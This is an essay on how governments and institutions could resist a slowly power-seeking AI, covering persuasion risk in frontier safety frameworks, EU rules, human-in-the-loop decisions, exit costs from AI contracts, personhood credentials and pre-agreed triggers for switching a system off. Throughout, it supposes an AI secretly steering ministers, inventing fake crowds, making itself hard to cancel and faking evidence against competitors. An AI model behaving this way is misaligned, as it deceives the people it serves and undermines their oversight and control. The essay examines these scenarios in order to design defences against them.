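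The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* no longer tracks persuasion. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that tracking persuasion had been one of the best features of the old framework.

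Persuasion is hard to measure, but a company that stops tracking the risk for that reason has less incentive to learn how. OpenAI does not appear to have restored the category since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour when staff use them, and guarding against misuse after release. These general safeguards might catch a scheming model, but they would not reveal how persuasive it was.

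European rules give OpenAI a reason to assess manipulation risk anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies with the most advanced models to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it to an acceptable level. The code is voluntary, but its drafters, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, call it a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Act's chapter on these models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Kennedys, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. It is too early to know how strictly regulators will judge a company's claim that its manipulation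 risk is acceptable.

The AI Act also bans some manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. A union leader who had won a good wage guarantee would struggle to prove such harm. The code's advantage over a company's own framework is that it expects companies to admit outside evaluators. A critique titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

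A general limit on AI persuasion would do considerable harm, because it would also stop a chatbot from helping a smoker to quit. Requiring accuracy would do less harm, and in the experiments by Costello and colleagues it reduced the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories far more than its ability to debunk them. But an accuracy requirement would do little to stop an AI that persuades people by offering attractive deals and describing them truthfully.

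### Keeping decisions with people

Wyoming would not let a chatbot run for mayor, and Albania's Constitutional Court held that using AI cannot transfer public powers. Rules like these stop an AI from formally holding office, but it could still hold office in practice if people sign whatever it recommends, so the law must address that too.

German administrative law allows a fully automatic official decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion. EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automatic score could count as such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The court looked at who had made the decision in practice, and a similar test could apply to a minister who never rejects an AI's advice.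 However, the right protects individuals, so it would help someone whose benefits an algorithm had stopped but not a citizen who disliked a treaty.

Requiring a human to approve each decision is a weak protection. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking that such policies expect. A rule could instead require office-holders to write down a provisional decision before reading the AI's advice, which would at least show how often the advice changed the outcome. This would take time, so governments would probably reserve it for major decisions.

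Disclosure lets others look for the same pattern. British government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, but by January 2025 they had published only 33. In 2025 *New Scientist* used an older law, on freedom of information, to obtain ChatGPT conversations in which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked which podcasts he should appear on. But ministers who expect to see their questions in the news may stop asking sensible ones or switch to a private account. Giving the records to an auditor immediately and to the public after some years would reduce that problem.

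Competing AI advisers could expose slanted advice even when a minister suspects nothing. If each of three systems independently had a 10% chance of secretly steering a government towards the same bad outcome, all three would do so in only 1 case in 1,000. If the cause were a flaw in common training methods, the figure could be close to 1 in 10. Current models are far from independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Advisers from different companies are still worth having, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and when they disagree, someone needs to know enough to find out why.

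### Making it cheaper to leave

A government stays in a bad arrangement if leaving costs more than it is worth. In the earlier example, leaving was worth 10 but cost 12, including a cancellation fee of 3. A law banning such fees would reduce the cost to 9, and the government would leave. The EU's Data Act works this way for cloud services, through which companies sell much of their AI. Customers can switch with at most two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers may not charge them for switching.

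The AI could respond by making the river rights worth more, so it helps to reduce several obstacles to cancellation at once. An expiry date ends the legal penalties on a known day, and the AI must then win a renewal, so its opponents no longer need to win a cancellation. EU procurement law normally limits framework agreements, under which public bodies place repeated orders, to four years. But an expiry date does not replace engineers who have retired, and officials can renew a contract out of habit.

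Limits on dependence deal with that problem. Since January 2025, EU banks have had to keep exit plans for critical services and consider whether they rely too much on one technology supplier. Governments could apply the same rule to themselves, but it would be expensive to keep a second supplier and a staff of engineers who are rarely needed. They would also have to check that the two suppliers were not reselling the same model.

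Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have shown that countries can leave even a shared electricity grid. Until February 2025 their grids were synchronised with a system controlled from Moscow. To prepare, they built new connections to the rest of Europe for about €1.6 billion, mostly EU money, and Lithuania practised running its grid alone for several hours in 2023. In 2024 all three gave notice that they would not renew the agreement, and the following February they left together without a blackout. This is good evidence that notice periods, rehearsals and a joint departure work. But leaving took almost eighteen years from when their prime ministers announced the aim in 2007, even though they wanted to leave the whole time. A government that was happy with its AI would have little reason to start preparing.

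Direct channels between the parties weaken the AI's position as a broker. Since 2011 most government contracts in Slovakia have taken effect only after publication online. If governments applied the same rule to their contracts with the AI, each could check whether the others had really signed and could demand equal terms. In the ten-government example, paying all ten the rate it had planned to pay only five would raise the AI's total payments from 50 to 100. But publication would reveal some trade secrets, and the AI could hide favours in side deals left out of the contracts.

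Governments also need a way to talk privately. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. A similar line between ministries would work only if the AI in question did not translate the messages, summarise them or arrange the calls.

### Proving that a crowd is real

An AI can make opponents feel alone or outnumbered by inventing people. Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a defence in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has no credential from it yet. The holder can use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their identity. The website can allow one account per credential, so an operator would need the credentials of a thousand real people to run a thousand invented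 personalities there.

The most ambitious attempt so far is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, which scans people's irises to make sure nobody registers twice. Spain ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024 over privacy concerns. EU countries are also due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, which could serve a similar purpose.

A credential shows that an account belongs to a person, but that person could still post an AI's words or rent the credential out. Renting 100,000 credentials at £20 each would cost £2 million and require 100,000 people to keep quiet, while renting ten would cost £200. Credentials would therefore work best against huge invented crowds and worst in a small professional forum, where a few fake members may do the most damage.

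A badly designed system would also end anonymity. From 2007 South Korea made large websites verify their users' identities. The regulator found that abusive comments fell by only about one percentage point, and in 2011 hackers stole the data of some 35 million users of one company's sites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year. Adler's credentials would hide people's names from websites, but someone thinking of exposing a powerful AI might not trust that protection. Others could be waiting for that person to act first, so forums should probably keep some space for people without credentials.

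Labels are a milder measure. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide what they are in order to influence a vote, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Labels do little to weaken an argument. When Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans in 2025, labelling them as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. But labels would help a general who is unsure how many people support him, because he could exclude AIs from the count. Labels fail when operators leave them off, as most sponsors of AI-made videos did in the 2026 midterms.

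### Agreeing in advance when to act

A general who knows that the union is real may still wait for it to act. In the earlier example, he gained 10 if they acted together and lost 30 if he acted alone, so he needed to be more than 75% sure that the union would act.

An *agreed trigger* is a public event after which everyone has promised to take a particular step. For example, the parties might all promise to stop using the AI within two days if it refuses an inspection or if an independent auditor proves that it lied to any of them. If such a promise raises the general's confidence in the union from 70% to 90%, acting is worth 10 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.1 = 6, even if his opinion of the AI hasn't changed. The trigger also settles when to act, even if a slow takeover never includes an obvious outrage.

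A pledge can be written to take effect only once enough parties have signed it. American states that want to elect the president by national popular vote have signed a compact that takes effect only when its members hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes, so no state risks anything by joining early. But enough parties may never sign, and the compact was still short of 270 votes in 2026, nineteen years after the first state joined.

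The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made the return of United Nations sanctions the default. If a government in the deal formally complained, sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one permanent member that was party to the deal could restore the sanctions alone. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to accept this. A contract with an AI could likewise end 30 days after a complaint unless the parties voted to continue it, so that delay, which normally helps the AI, would work against it.

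Promises fail when the people who must carry them out change their minds. The euro countries agreed to penalise members with large budget deficits, but in 2003 their finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany. A precise trigger for acting against an AI is harder to argue about, but the AI can more easily stay just below it. A loose trigger causes false alarms, and an AI could fake evidence to have an honest competitor switched off. It therefore makes sense to start with a reversible step, such as running the power grid by hand for a month while investigators look at the evidence.

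A parliament could set such a trigger by law, governments could put one in a treaty, and union members could vote for one. The general should not arrange one privately with the union, because a secret pact to override the government would look like a coup and might be one. He needs a law that specifies in advance when the army must stop taking the system's advice.

### Rules that bind only the honest

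Anyone running an open model on their own computers can ignore companies' manipulation thresholds, and an AI seeking power would be unlikely to label its accounts as AI-run. Google DeepMind concedes that its safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies provide similar protection. Its framework also lets it treat a competitor's equally capable but less protected model as a reason to think that releasing its own would add little risk. This is logical for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

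The objection is weaker against rules on office and contracts, because these bind the people whom the AI needs. Even if it lies to a minister, it cannot make a court enforce an agreement that is void because nobody published it. Banks, ministries and grid operators mostly follow the law, and an AI without an army depends on them. The officials who apply the rules could still trust the AI themselves. A contract with a fixed end date will expire even if none of them suspects anything, unless one of them signs a renewal.
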